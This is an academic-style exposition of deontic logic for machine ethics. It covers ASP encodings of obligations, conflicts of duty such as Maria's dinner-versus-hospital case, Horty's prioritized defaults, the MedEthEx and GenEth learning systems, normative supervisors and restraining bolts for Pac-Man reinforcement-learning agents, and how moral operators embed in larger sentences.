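Here `todo` satisfies "ought implies can" and `duty` does not, a distinction much like Thomason's between two kinds of context. The table shows how the repairs handle four cases.

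| What happens | Dated duty | Rule against wasting charge | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot wastes its charge, no delivery | breach | breach | breach and blame |
| Battery fails by chance, no delivery | breach | no breach | breach, no blame |
| Customer cancels at five, no delivery | breach | no breach | no breach |
| Robot wastes its charge, stranger swaps the battery, delivery on time | no breach | breach | no breach |

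The program comes closest to the judgments in the Adams experiment, but only because the programmer wrote the last rule. A robot that deliberately locked itself in a cupboard would escape blame, since no rule covers that case. The planner can also look ahead, so if it treats `breach` as something to avoid and can predict that the battery will be flat at four, it will stay out of the car park.

### When refusing counts as being unable

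The common core of Hatschka and colleagues never allows an obligation without the matching deed because of the way it treats possibility. In the rules below, `-Dia(X)` means that X is not an option:

```
:- O(X), -Dia(X).
-Dia(X) :- -Do(X), act(X).
```

The constraint is "ought implies can". The rule below it makes an act impossible if the agent has decided against it. If an answer set contains both `O(deliver)` and `-Do(deliver)`, the rule adds `-Dia(deliver)` and the constraint rejects the set. Another rule makes the agent either do or not do each listed act, so every answer set with `O(deliver)` also contains `Do(deliver)`, which means that "ought" implies "does" here.

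Hatschka and colleagues state that `-Dia` covers both inability and a decision not to act. The battery example can be encoded by extending the core with `deliver` as an act and their usual soft constraint for a duty, `:~ -O(deliver). [1:2]`. Adding the fact `-Dia(deliver)` then represents a flat battery, and adding `-Do(deliver)` instead represents a robot that refuses. Both programs incur the same penalty and have the same best answer set, in which the delivery is impossible, does not happen and is not obligatory. The output therefore doesn't show whether the robot was unable to deliver or refused to.

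The core works better while the choice is still open. The soft constraint penalises the absence of the duty, whatever caused it. If the programmer adds `-Dia(deliver) :- Do(detour).` and lists `detour` as an act, taking the detour removes the duty and incurs the penalty, so the solver avoids it. Draining the battery therefore does not avoid the penalty if the program includes both the detour and its effect. The problem arises when another component has already made the decision and passes it to the program as a fact.

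Replacing the rule that turns refusal into impossibility with `:~ O(X), -Do(X). [1:1]` adds a minor penalty for leaving a duty undone. A free robot then delivers the medicine, one that refuses still has the duty but violates it, and one with a flat battery has no duty. If the rule were simply deleted, the solver could keep `O(deliver)` without having the robot deliver anything, because the soft constraint penalises a missing duty but not a missing delivery.

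## Resolving conflicts between obligations

Two duties can conflict even when each could be fulfilled on its own. Suppose Maria has promised to have dinner with a friend, but her child starts to choke just before she leaves. She can keep the appointment or take the child to hospital, but not both. Logicians call this kind of case Plato's dilemma, although Plato's own example was whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad. Maria should clearly help her child, but it is difficult to derive that answer from a code that contains both "keep your promises" and "help your child in an emergency".

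### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Let d stand for "Maria goes to the dinner", and suppose the emergency gives her a duty to miss it. She then has the duties Od and O¬d, which violates the no-conflict axiom of standard deontic logic (SDL). Deleting the axiom does not help. Let q be any sentence at all, such as "Maria burns down the restaurant":

1. Od and O¬d. These are her two duties.
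2. O(d & ¬d). This follows by aggregation, the SDL rule that combines any two duties into one.
3. (d & ¬d) → q. This is a theorem, because a contradiction implies everything.
4. Oq. This follows from lines 2 and 3 by the inheritance rule.

Logicians call this result deontic explosion.

An engineer might avoid the contradiction by writing the second duty as Oh, where h is "Maria takes the child to hospital". Going to dinner and going to hospital are logically compatible, so SDL allows both duties. But aggregation gives O(d & h), and if "ought" implies "can", then Maria can do both. She can't, so the contradiction returns, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

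### Logics that tolerate conflicts

*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) lists three requirements that Goble set for a logic of conflicting duties. Conflicts must be consistent, they must not cause an explosion, and the logic must still explain why certain ordinary arguments seem valid. There are three ways to meet the first two requirements, each of which blocks a different line of the proof:

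- Non-aggregative logics reject line 2. Goble's preference semantics, which makes each of two incompatible promises binding, is an example.
- Paraconsistent logics reject line 3, so a contradiction no longer implies everything.
- Inheritance-free logics reject the step to line 4, or allow it only in some cases.

The third requirement is harder to meet. Suppose Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or do public service, and his religion forbids him to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to do public service. The natural proof combines the two duties, infers "he serves" from "he fights or serves, and he does not fight", and concludes that serving is therefore obligatory. This proof uses the same three kinds of step, so the simplest form of each of the three logics blocks it too.

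The puzzle goes back to a 1973 paper by Bas van Fraassen, who let duties be combined as long as someone could fulfil them jointly, which is true of Smith's duties but not Maria's. This test must apply to the original duties, not to duties derived from them. By inheritance, Od implies that Maria ought to go to the dinner or burn down the restaurant. She could fulfil this derived duty while missing the dinner, so it is compatible with O¬d. Combining the two would again oblige her to burn down the restaurant.

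Even a logic that represents all this correctly only describes Maria's conflict. It needs some way for one duty to override another before it can imply that she should go to the hospital.

### Prima facie duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross of the letter puzzle) called a duty *prima facie* if a stronger duty can override it. What someone ought to do, all things considered, depends on all the prima facie duties that apply. Ross listed seven, which *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) summarises as fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, not causing harm, and self-improvement. Maria's promise falls under fidelity.

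This distinction offers a defence of SDL. If O means "ought, all things considered", Maria has only one obligation, so her case does not violate the no-conflict axiom. But SDL then leaves out the difficult part of the reasoning, because it has no way to derive a final verdict from prima facie duties.

### Defaults with priorities

John Horty models that reasoning with default rules, which apply unless something defeats them. As *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) explains, his theory has a set of facts, a set of defaults and a priority order on the defaults. Maria's case has two defaults:

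- δ₁: if she has promised to go to dinner, she goes.
- δ₂: if her child is in an emergency, she goes to the hospital.

The facts are the promise, the emergency and the impossibility of doing both. A scenario is a set of defaults that she might act on. It is proper if it contains exactly the defaults that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A default is triggered if its condition holds, conflicted if the scenario already implies the opposite of its conclusion, and defeated if a triggered default of higher priority supports an incompatible conclusion.

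Both defaults are triggered. If δ₂ has the higher priority, it defeats δ₁, so the only proper scenario is {δ₂} and Maria ought to go to the hospital. If neither has priority, {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both proper. On a bold reading, something is obligatory if at least one proper scenario supports it, so Maria has each duty but no duty to do both, which is impossible. On a cautious reading, every proper scenario must support it, so her only duty is to do one or the other.

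*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which builds on Horty's framework, also describes theories in which reasons set the priority order, so the order can vary from case to case. An obligation to help a child can then outrank an obligation to attend a dinner if the child is choking, but not if the child has a grazed knee.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) builds on an older kind of default logic, in which a rule applies if its conclusion is consistent with what the reasoner has already concluded. If Maria applies the dinner rule first, she can no longer apply the hospital rule. To prevent this, the calculus needs an explicit order for applying the rules.

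Guido Governatori and colleagues developed defeasible deontic logic, which uses a superiority relation between rules. A rule yields an obligation if its condition holds and every applicable rule for the opposite is inferior to some applicable rule for that obligation. If the emergency rule is superior to the dinner rule, the logic derives O¬d. If neither rule is superior, it derives neither duty. A robot in Maria's position that acted only on derived duties could then stay at home and do nothing, which even the cautious reading of Horty's theory forbids.

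The logic also has defeaters, rules that can block a conclusion but cannot establish its opposite. A defeater could release Maria from the dinner in an emergency without requiring her to do anything else.

### Writing priorities as exceptions

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, present a proof system that adopts the bold reading. They argue that a cautious reasoner would discard too many viable obligations. Each line of a proof records the conditions that must hold and the constraints it must respect. A derivation that follows the rules but violates these conditions or constraints is only a "paraproof" and does not establish its conclusion.

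One example is Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his father for murder although tradition forbids him to dishonour a parent. The system proves each duty separately, but the derivation that combines them is a paraproof. The same is true of Maria's two duties.

Piazza and Sabatini let one duty override another by writing an exception into the weaker norm. For instance, a ban on killing a dog gets the constraint "unless it is attacking a child". Adding "unless there is an emergency" to Maria's dinner norm turns the derivation of Od into a paraproof, and only the hospital duty remains.

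They also prove that adding a norm to a code never removes an obligation that was already provable, so a new norm about emergencies cannot override the dinner norm until somebody rewrites the dinner norm itself. Anyone writing a long code would have to compare its norms in pairs, and 20 norms make 190 pairs. The advantage is that an inspector can find every exception in the norm it limits.

### Levels and weights

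Hatschka and colleagues rank duties through the penalties attached to their soft constraints. Their encoding of the dinner case in answer set programming (ASP) adds the following to their common core, apart from the facts:

```
:~ Happens(emergency), -O(help). [1:3]
:~ -O(meet). [1:2]
:- Do(meet), Do(help).
```

The numbers in brackets are a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties.

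| Maria's obligation | Penalty at level 3 | Penalty at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| help the child | 0 | 1 |
| meet the friend | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 1 | 1 |

The only optimal answer set contains the duty to help. The result would be the same if a hundred friends were waiting, because no number of penalties at level 2 can outweigh one at level 3.

To assign levels in a longer code, Hatschka and colleagues start from statements that one duty is more important than another. Duties that outrank nothing get the lowest level. The programmer sets these aside, gives the next level to those that outrank none of the remaining duties, and repeats. Awkwardly, a duty that nobody has compared with the others also gets the lowest level, because it outranks nothing. If the programmer forgets to compare a duty to obtain consent with anything else, that duty gets the same level as the dinner and a lower one than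 the hospital trip. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding makes all duties comparable, and that some codes may call for solutions that cannot be compared.

Weights allow several lesser duties to match a greater one at the same level. Suppose Maria's child has only a sprained wrist, and going to the hospital would make her miss three appointments, including the dinner. To make the three appointments together equal to the hospital trip, Hatschka and colleagues' method gives each appointment a weight of 1 and the trip a weight of 3. Either choice then carries a penalty of 3. However, the common core's minor penalty for each obligation adds 1 if she goes to the hospital and 3 if she keeps the appointments. The solver therefore always chooses the hospital, although the programmer intended a tie.

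With a fourth appointment, keeping the appointments would outweigh the duty to help. That may be reasonable if someone has a sprained wrist, but it would be deeply wrong if a child were choking, so the programmer has to know in advance which duties can be added together.

### Learning priorities from ethicists

Anderson, Anderson and Armen thought Ross's theory needed a decision procedure, since he relied on intuition when duties conflict and people can use intuition to rationalise whatever they want to do. Their program MedEthEx learns a procedure for setting priorities between duties from cases on which ethicists agree.

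It deals with one medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both actions from −2 to 2 on three duties: not causing harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. There are 18 possible cases, and the researchers trained it on four:

1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs.
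2. A patient refuses a drug that would relieve some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe.
3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer.
4. A patient refuses simple surgery for a large facial growth, apparently because he is depressed.

The table shows the score for accepting the decision minus the score for trying again.

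| Case | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | +3 | accept |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | +2 | accept |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | +2 | try again |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | +2 | try again |

No set of positive weights can reproduce these verdicts. Let n, b and a be the weights of the three duties, in the order of the columns. Case 1 requires 3a to be greater than 4n + 4b, and case 3 requires 2n + 2b to be greater than 2a. Doubling the second condition makes 4n + 4b greater than 4a, so 3a would have to be greater than 4a, which is impossible if a is positive. Anderson and colleagues therefore use inductive logic programming, which learns rules from positive and negative examples. MedEthEx learned that the health worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Under this rule,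 the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal however much harm follows.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a more general program that can learn principles for any dilemma. Suppose an ethicist enters Maria's case. Going to the hospital scores −1 for keeping promises and 2 for preventing harm, while going to dinner scores 1 and −2. GenEth starts from a principle that ranks every action above every other, then raises the principle's thresholds just enough that it no longer ranks dinner above the hospital. From this one case, it would learn to prefer an action unless it is worse at preventing harm by four points. If the child has a grazed knee and the difference is only two points, the principle still ranks each action above the other, so the ethicist would need to enter that case as well.

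The published driving example has the same weakness. GenEth used six cases to learn when a car should take control from its driver. In the resulting principle, being better at staying in lane is a sufficient reason to prefer an action, and so is being better at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver is heading straight for a pedestrian, and the car could swerve into an empty lane. Taking control is preferable because it prevents harm, but not taking control is also preferable because it keeps the car in its lane. Anderson and Anderson say that more cases would refine the principle, but someone would have to think of this case before it could be added.

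Five ethicists each answered 28 questions as a test of the principles for four kinds of dilemma. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88 percent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because 60 percent of the questions were training cases and one of the ethicists, who worked on the project, agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85 percent.

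### Whether intuitions are good evidence

Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* objects to using ethicists' verdicts as data. Moral intuitions vary with morally irrelevant details, and Hooker and Kim think ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. They concede that the review they cite for this compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not study their intuitions directly. They also argue that a major reason for building self-driving cars is to avoid human error, so it would be odd to train a car's ethics on human intuitions.

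A further objection concerns autonomy. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. Hooker and Kim say that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but at only −2 if there were a single shareholder. This would be a serious problem for a system that adds up scores, but the clauses that MedEthEx learned don't add them. Under one clause, a large enough difference in autonomy decides the case regardless of the other scores. That clause came from cases about patients refusing treatment, though, so it isn't evidence of what ethicists would say about the manager.

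Hooker and Kim prefer to derive rules from consistency. An agent must be able to believe that she could still act on her reasons if everyone with the same reasons acted as she does. Maria passes this test if she breaks her dinner promise in order to save a choking child, because people would still make dinner appointments if everyone did the same. The test therefore permits her to go to the hospital but does not by itself require it.

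*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a practical obstacle to learning from verdicts. What is right is often controversial, so "correct" labels are much harder to obtain for ethical cases than for tissue samples, which a pathologist can label as healthy or abnormal.

### Referring the conflict to a human

MedEthEx passes difficult decisions to its user, and Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since not choosing is a choice. A robot looking after a choking child cannot wait for an ethics committee. When a patient refuses treatment, the machine can refer the decision to the health worker, who usually has time to think. In an emergency, the machine also needs a rule for what to do until somebody answers, and that rule settles the conflict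 if the answer comes too late.

### Does every conflict have an answer?

The methods give the same result in Maria's case once somebody has ranked her duties, but they give different results when the conflict is between equally important promises to Ann and Ben.

| Method | Result for the two promises |
|---|---|
| Non-aggregative logic | both duties |
| Horty, bold reading | both duties |
| Horty, cautious reading | a duty to keep one or the other |
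| Defeasible deontic logic | neither duty |
| Piazza and Sabatini | each duty is provable, but not both together |
| ASP with equal weights | two best answer sets, with one duty in each |

Someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas will want both duties to hold, because an agent does wrong whichever promise she breaks, while someone who thinks wrongdoing is always avoidable will prefer a single duty to keep one promise or the other. They would still disagree if O meant "ought, all things considered", because in a genuine dilemma neither duty overrides the other.

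The methods also differ in how much structure the ranking must have. Horty's order can leave two duties unranked relative to each other, while levels in ASP give every duty a place. Weights require the most structure, because duties as different as gratitude and justice must share a numerical scale.

### What Maria still owes her friend

Ross thought that an overridden duty keeps some force, so someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress should still feel some compunction and make it up to the person she let down. Bernard Williams used regret of this kind to argue that conflicts of duty resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. If I believe that Tweety flies and then learn that he is a penguin, I give up the belief. But a desire I decide not to satisfy can persist, and Williams thought the same was true of an "ought" I decide not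 to act on.

This is a reason to be careful with default logic, which researchers developed for reasoning about beliefs. Once a more specific rule defeats "Tweety flies", there is no reason left to believe it, but Maria still owes her friend an explanation after her dinner obligation is overridden. Writing an exception into the dinner norm would miss this, because it would treat her as having broken no rule and owing nobody anything, like the owner of a seaside cottage with a fence.

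Engineers can keep the overridden duty by recording prima facie duties separately:

```
reason(dinner) :- promised, not released.
reason(hospital) :- emergency.
ought(hospital) :- reason(hospital).
ought(dinner) :- reason(dinner), not reason(hospital).
explain :- reason(dinner), not ought(dinner).
```

If Maria has promised to meet her friend for dinner and there is an emergency, the program derives that she ought to go to the hospital and should explain herself to her friend. If the friend has released her from the promise, the program no longer derives `reason(dinner)`, and she owes no explanation. Horty's theory could support a similar rule, since the dinner default stays triggered even when the hospital default defeats it. The common core of Hatschka and colleagues records only that she has no duty to meet her friend, together with a penalty.

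### Who sets the order

None of these logics implies that a child's life matters more than a dinner. In ASP the programmer decides this by choosing levels, and in the Andersons' systems the ethicists decide it through their verdicts. Someone also has to adopt the rule that specific norms override general ones, and that rule would not help Maria, because neither "keep your promises" nor "help your child in an emergency" is a special case of the other.

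A realist can regard the priority order as an attempt to state moral facts, and a non-cognitivist as an expression of what its writers care about most, without changing the proofs.

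## Norm reasoners attached to learning agents

The programs for Maria's case settle a single conflict. A machine in a changing environment has to work out its duties again at every step, then choose among the actions those duties allow. Engineers often use reinforcement learning to teach machines how to choose. The machine tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to predict which action will bring the most reward, so it will learn to break a norm if doing so brings more reward.

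*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a normative supervisor, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, in which superior rules can defeat inferior ones.

The researchers tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells and wins by eating all 97 food pellets. Two ghosts wander at random, and Pac-Man loses if it runs into one. After it eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts are "scared" for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. A "vegan" code forbids eating any ghost, and a "vegetarian" code forbids eating the blue one but allows eating the other.

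### How the supervisor filters a move

Suppose Pac-Man follows the vegan code and is at (2,3), with a scared ghost just north at (2,4) and a wall to the south.

1. The supervisor translates the state of the game into facts: the two positions, that the ghost is scared, and that Pac-Man can go north, east or west, or stop.
2. A theorem prover derives the prohibitions in force. Going north is forbidden, and so is stopping, because the ghost could move into Pac-Man and Pac-Man would eat it.
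3. The supervisor removes those two moves.
4. Pac-Man goes east or west, whichever has the higher predicted reward.

If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. For each move, it assumes the move is obligatory, runs the prover, and calculates a score by subtracting the number of rules this defeats from the number that apply. It then allows the moves with the highest score. The score doesn't reflect how serious each violation is, so splitting one prohibition into two can change which move scores highest. Makinson and van der Torre found a similar dependence on wording in input/output logic.

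### Why a ban on eating became a ban on moving

Pac-Man's only actions are moving and stopping. It eats a scared ghost when the two end up in the same cell, so a filter on actions can't apply "do not eat ghosts" directly. The programmers had to add rules such as "if a scared ghost is within range to the north and eating it is forbidden, then going north is forbidden."

The programmers decided that any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost counts as eating one. Prohibiting such moves resembles applying the inheritance rule for prohibitions, but the logic does not supply this prohibition. "Pac-Man goes north" does not logically imply "Pac-Man eats a ghost", because the ghost may well move away. The programmers were deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the original norm doesn't mention.

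Hatschka and colleagues met the same problem when they rebuilt the supervisor in answer set programming (ASP), encoding norms as weighted soft constraints. They replaced the ban on eating with bans on moves that could bring Pac-Man and a scared ghost together. Even a simple norm needed many constraints, and they suggest that separate software could work out which movements a norm rules out.

### Wins, ghosts and seconds

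The original tests had only 100 games each. The group later trained its agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000 games for each code, and Hatschka and colleagues used the same numbers for the ASP version. The table gives results for an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Code | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
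| none | none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 | 870 | – |
| vegan | defeasible logic | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 | 10.1 s |
| vegan | ASP | 91.2% | 1,217 | 13 | 18 | 6.7 s |
| vegetarian | defeasible logic | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 790 | 9.8 s |
| vegetarian | ASP | 90.6% | 1,366 | 1 | 788 | 6.5 s |

With the vegan code, the original supervisor cut the number of ghosts eaten from 1,740 to 43 without making Pac-Man lose noticeably more games. How much a supervisor has to do depends on what the agent has learned. Another agent, whose training did not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, avoided both kinds, eating only 67 without a supervisor and 20 with one.

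Hatschka and colleagues report that their version was faster and ate fewer forbidden ghosts under both codes. The gain in speed is clear, but the drop from 43 to 31 ghosts under the vegan code could easily be chance. For the vegetarian code, their comparison appears to use the original supervisor's 100-game trial, in which the agent ate one blue ghost, rather than the 1,000-game test, in which it ate none.

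### Violations that remain

Most of the remaining vegan violations happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. Every move was then forbidden, including stopping. The supervisor could pick the least bad move, but it had not looked ahead to keep Pac-Man out of the corridor.

Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without the supervisor finding any forbidden move. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell together, the ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it. The supervisor checks the move beforehand, when the ghost is not yet scared, so no prohibition applies. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that acts wrongly because it cannot recognise the act as wrong.

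The supervisor saves a report of each violation it detects, and people can use these reports to improve the code. One improvement steered Pac-Man away from four risky places when a ghost was near. A stricter one banned it from the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never be scared. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts in 1,000 games but won only 13.9 percent of them. Its learned predictions did not account for the ban, so it kept trying to enter a forbidden cell. Sometimes its next-best option was to stop, and it stood there until a ghost caught it.

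In another test, the ban on eating ghosts lapsed for the rest of a game once Pac-Man had broken it. Pac-Man broke the ban in 55 games and ate 97 ghosts. The researchers think the extra rewards taught it to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. That is plausible, although the increase from at most 43 violations under the ordinary vegan code is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers recommend giving the norms a role in training as well.

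### Whether temporal logic can express norms

Engineers have methods for training agents to satisfy safety requirements written in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "next". *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) examines whether these methods also work for norms.

Translating "p is obligatory" as "always p" fails immediately. "p is permitted" means that not-p isn't obligatory, so it would become "p happens at some point", and a robot permitted to enter a room would have to enter it eventually. The paper proves that no other temporal formula will do either, if the formula has to be true of exactly the sequences that comply with the norm:

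1. Take an obligation and a sequence of states that complies with it. The formula for the obligation is true of that sequence.
2. The negation of the formula should mean that there is no such obligation, which is a permission.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so the sequence complies with it too, and the negation is also true.
4. The formula and its negation are both true, which is a contradiction.

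This proof does not depend on time and would work in any logic with ordinary negation whose formulas must be true exactly when somebody complies. Standard deontic logic (SDL) avoids the problem because Op can be true while p is false.

Temporal logic can still describe compliant behaviour. The sequences that comply with "if q, then p is obligatory" are those where "always, if q then p" is true. Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such descriptions for whole codes by using defeasible deontic logic to check every combination of basic facts. But these descriptions fail to capture duties that arise from a violation, such as the duty in the gentle murder example, where killing is forbidden but anyone who kills must do it gently. If the description allows only full compliance, nobody kills and the rule about gentleness never applies. If it also accepts a violation followed by the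 required second-best act, it allows any gentle murder.

A game about a travelling merchant shows the difference. The merchant must avoid places with bandits but, if attacked, must hand over its goods. It can't reach the market without passing through one dangerous place, and a more rewarding route goes through a second.

| Method | What the merchant does |
|---|---|
| Temporal logic, full compliance | never leaves the area around its home |
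| Temporal logic, second-best acts accepted | goes through both dangerous places, handing over its goods |
| Normative supervisor | goes through the first, hands over its goods, and avoids the second |

### Penalties during training

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used the supervisor's verdicts in training, but only on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost, because its simpler learning method could not handle the full game.

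A later approach uses restraining bolts, named after a device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey. The original bolts reward an agent for satisfying formulas of temporal logic. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalise violations instead, because an agent rewarded whenever it complied could collect more reward by prolonging the game, even when its norms required nothing.

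Each norm gets a small automaton that subtracts points when it detects a violation. This resembles Anderson's definition of obligation in terms of sanctions. It also preserves duties that arise from a violation, because the merchant loses points for entering a dangerous place and loses points again if it then keeps its goods.

The designer still has to choose the penalties. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) calculates them from a ranking of the norms. In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid danger. The penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering danger. The more important norm has the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant also earns rewards for selling goods at the market. The penalties are the smallest that produce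 the right behaviour given the other rewards, so they do not measure moral importance. A rise in the price of ore could make them too small.

With these penalties, an agent that learns the best possible behaviour is guaranteed to minimise violations in order of priority. However, the guarantee gives less weight to later violations. If each step reduces their weight by 10 percent, one violation now counts for more than two violations seven steps later. Even for two norms in this small world, the calculation takes about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

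In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) combined the bolts with neural networks and searched for good penalties by trial and error. They also gave up strict priorities, under which a self-driving car that ranks avoiding collisions first will stay in the garage, because any trip carries some risk. Their search instead gives each rank of norms ten times the weight of the rank below, so a large improvement on a lesser norm can outweigh a small loss on a more important one.

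The experiments used a smaller Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets. One code required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points and included the vegan ban on eating ghosts as a less important norm, so ideally Pac-Man would eat exactly one ghost per game. The table compares two standard learning methods, PPO and DQN.

| Code | Method | Games won | Games without the required ghost | Ghosts eaten per game |
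|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | PPO | 85% | 73% | 3.64 |
| vegan | PPO | 89% | – | 0.005 |
| one ghost required, otherwise vegan | PPO | 82% | 4% | 1.03 |
| one ghost required, otherwise vegan | DQN | 18% | 41% | 0.09 |

PPO handled the conflict well, but DQN mostly followed the less important norm. With the plain vegan code, both methods violated the ban on eating ghosts less often than two systems that plan with answer set programming (ASP), whose agents ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game. With the vegetarian code, no method was clearly better.

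Bolts let an agent learn to avoid trouble several moves ahead, but they only penalise violations. The supervisor blocks a forbidden move whenever it recognises one and a permitted move is available. The supervisor's norms are also easier to change, because adding one doesn't require retraining.

### Language models as translators

The supervisor and the bolts both need the relevant facts as input. In Pac-Man the game supplies these, but Neufeld and colleagues note that in other settings, errors in recognising facts would lead to undeserved or missing penalties. Recognition failed even in Pac-Man when their agents learned from images of the game. These agents ate an average of 0.1 blue ghosts per game under the vegetarian code, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart.

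This problem is harder for an agent built on a language model, whose actions may be emails or commands. A supervisor can stop it from revealing a patient's diagnosis only if something recognises which emails reveal one. GRACE, the system by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, similarly separates a deontic module from the component that chooses actions, so it needs the same kind of recognition.

Language models can also help to write norms, though their drafts in Farjami, Redondi and Valentino's experiment sometimes contained syntax errors or doubtful moral premises. A prover rejects syntax errors but accepts a well-formed norm that is wrong. For example, a model might translate "do not eat ghosts" as a ban on moving into a scared ghost's cell. This looks reasonable but allows Pac-Man to eat a ghost by standing still while it moves into his cell. A designer would have to find this mistake by playing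 the game or thinking through the possible positions.

### What a compliance score measures

The Pac-Man tests measure how often an agent breaks a given code in a small world whose rules the designers know completely. They provide good evidence that a logical filter or a set of penalties can change what a learning agent does. They do not test whether the code is right, and with the same penalty method Pac-Man learned to avoid eating ghosts under one code and to eat one as early as possible under another.

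Most of the tests also provide little evidence about which deontic logic is right. The defeasible-logic and ASP supervisors had similar results although they treat broken duties differently. This difference hardly matters under the vegan and vegetarian codes, which contain only prohibitions and no duties that arise from a violation. The merchant game does distinguish the methods, but only because its designers had already decided that the merchant should avoid the second dangerous place after entering the first.

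Neufeld and colleagues justify using one logic for ethics and law by saying that ethical and legal norms differ only in how they arise, not in what follows from them. This is a philosophical claim that game-playing experiments cannot confirm. Someone might object, for instance, that a legal duty ends when the law is repealed, whereas a moral duty cannot be repealed. Knoks and Slavkovik observe in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that researchers who build moral agents with reinforcement learning tend to set moral philosophy aside.

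## Moral operators inside negations, conditionals and beliefs

A norm that only blocks one of Pac-Man's moves can be stated on its own, but people also use moral words inside longer sentences. "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" asserts neither that lying is wrong nor that getting your brother to lie is. But anyone who accepts it and thinks lying is wrong has to conclude that getting your brother to lie is wrong. The argument is valid only if "wrong" means the same thing inside the conditional as it does alone. The philosopher Peter Geach used this point against non-cognitivists. If "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying, it is unclear what the same words express in a conditional that someone can accept without disapproving of anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, most recent innovations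 in non-cognitivism come from attempts to answer him.

### Three sentences in four systems

Deontic formalisms differ in where they let a moral operator go. Let l stand for "Ann lies" and b for "Ann gets her brother to lie", and take three sentences:

- Negation: lying is not forbidden.
- Conditional: if lying is forbidden, getting your brother to lie is forbidden.
- Belief: Ann believes that lying is forbidden.

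The table gives the closest translation in each system. For the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), it leaves out the agent, time and situation.

| System | Negation | Conditional | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDL | ¬Fl | Fl → Fb | none |
| DCEC | ¬O(¬lie) | O(¬lie) → O(¬brother) | B(O(¬lie)) |
| Input/output logic | none | (¬l, ¬b) | none |
| ASP constraints | `:- -lie.` | `:- -lie, not -brother.` | none |

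Standard deontic logic (SDL) lets its operators apply to any formula, including one that already contains them. It has no belief operator, though logicians can add one. Geach's argument is valid in SDL, but the material conditional represents "if" as poorly here as it did in Chisholm's story. Someone who thinks lying is permissible must also accept "if lying is forbidden, murder is obligatory", because a material conditional is true whenever its first half is false.

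DCEC can express all three sentences. Its agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs, so if Ann believes the conditional and that lying is forbidden, she also believes that getting her brother to lie is forbidden. DCEC can also represent moral error, because B(O(¬lie)) can be true when O(¬lie) is false. But an agent's obligation must be to do or omit an action, so O cannot apply to another O. The verdict of the double effect test is harder to embed. The test depends on what the prover can and cannot prove, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define it outside the language. The system can determine that an act complies with the doctrine, but the agents in the model may not know this. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would like to write "a knows that b knows that c's action complies", but leave this to future work.

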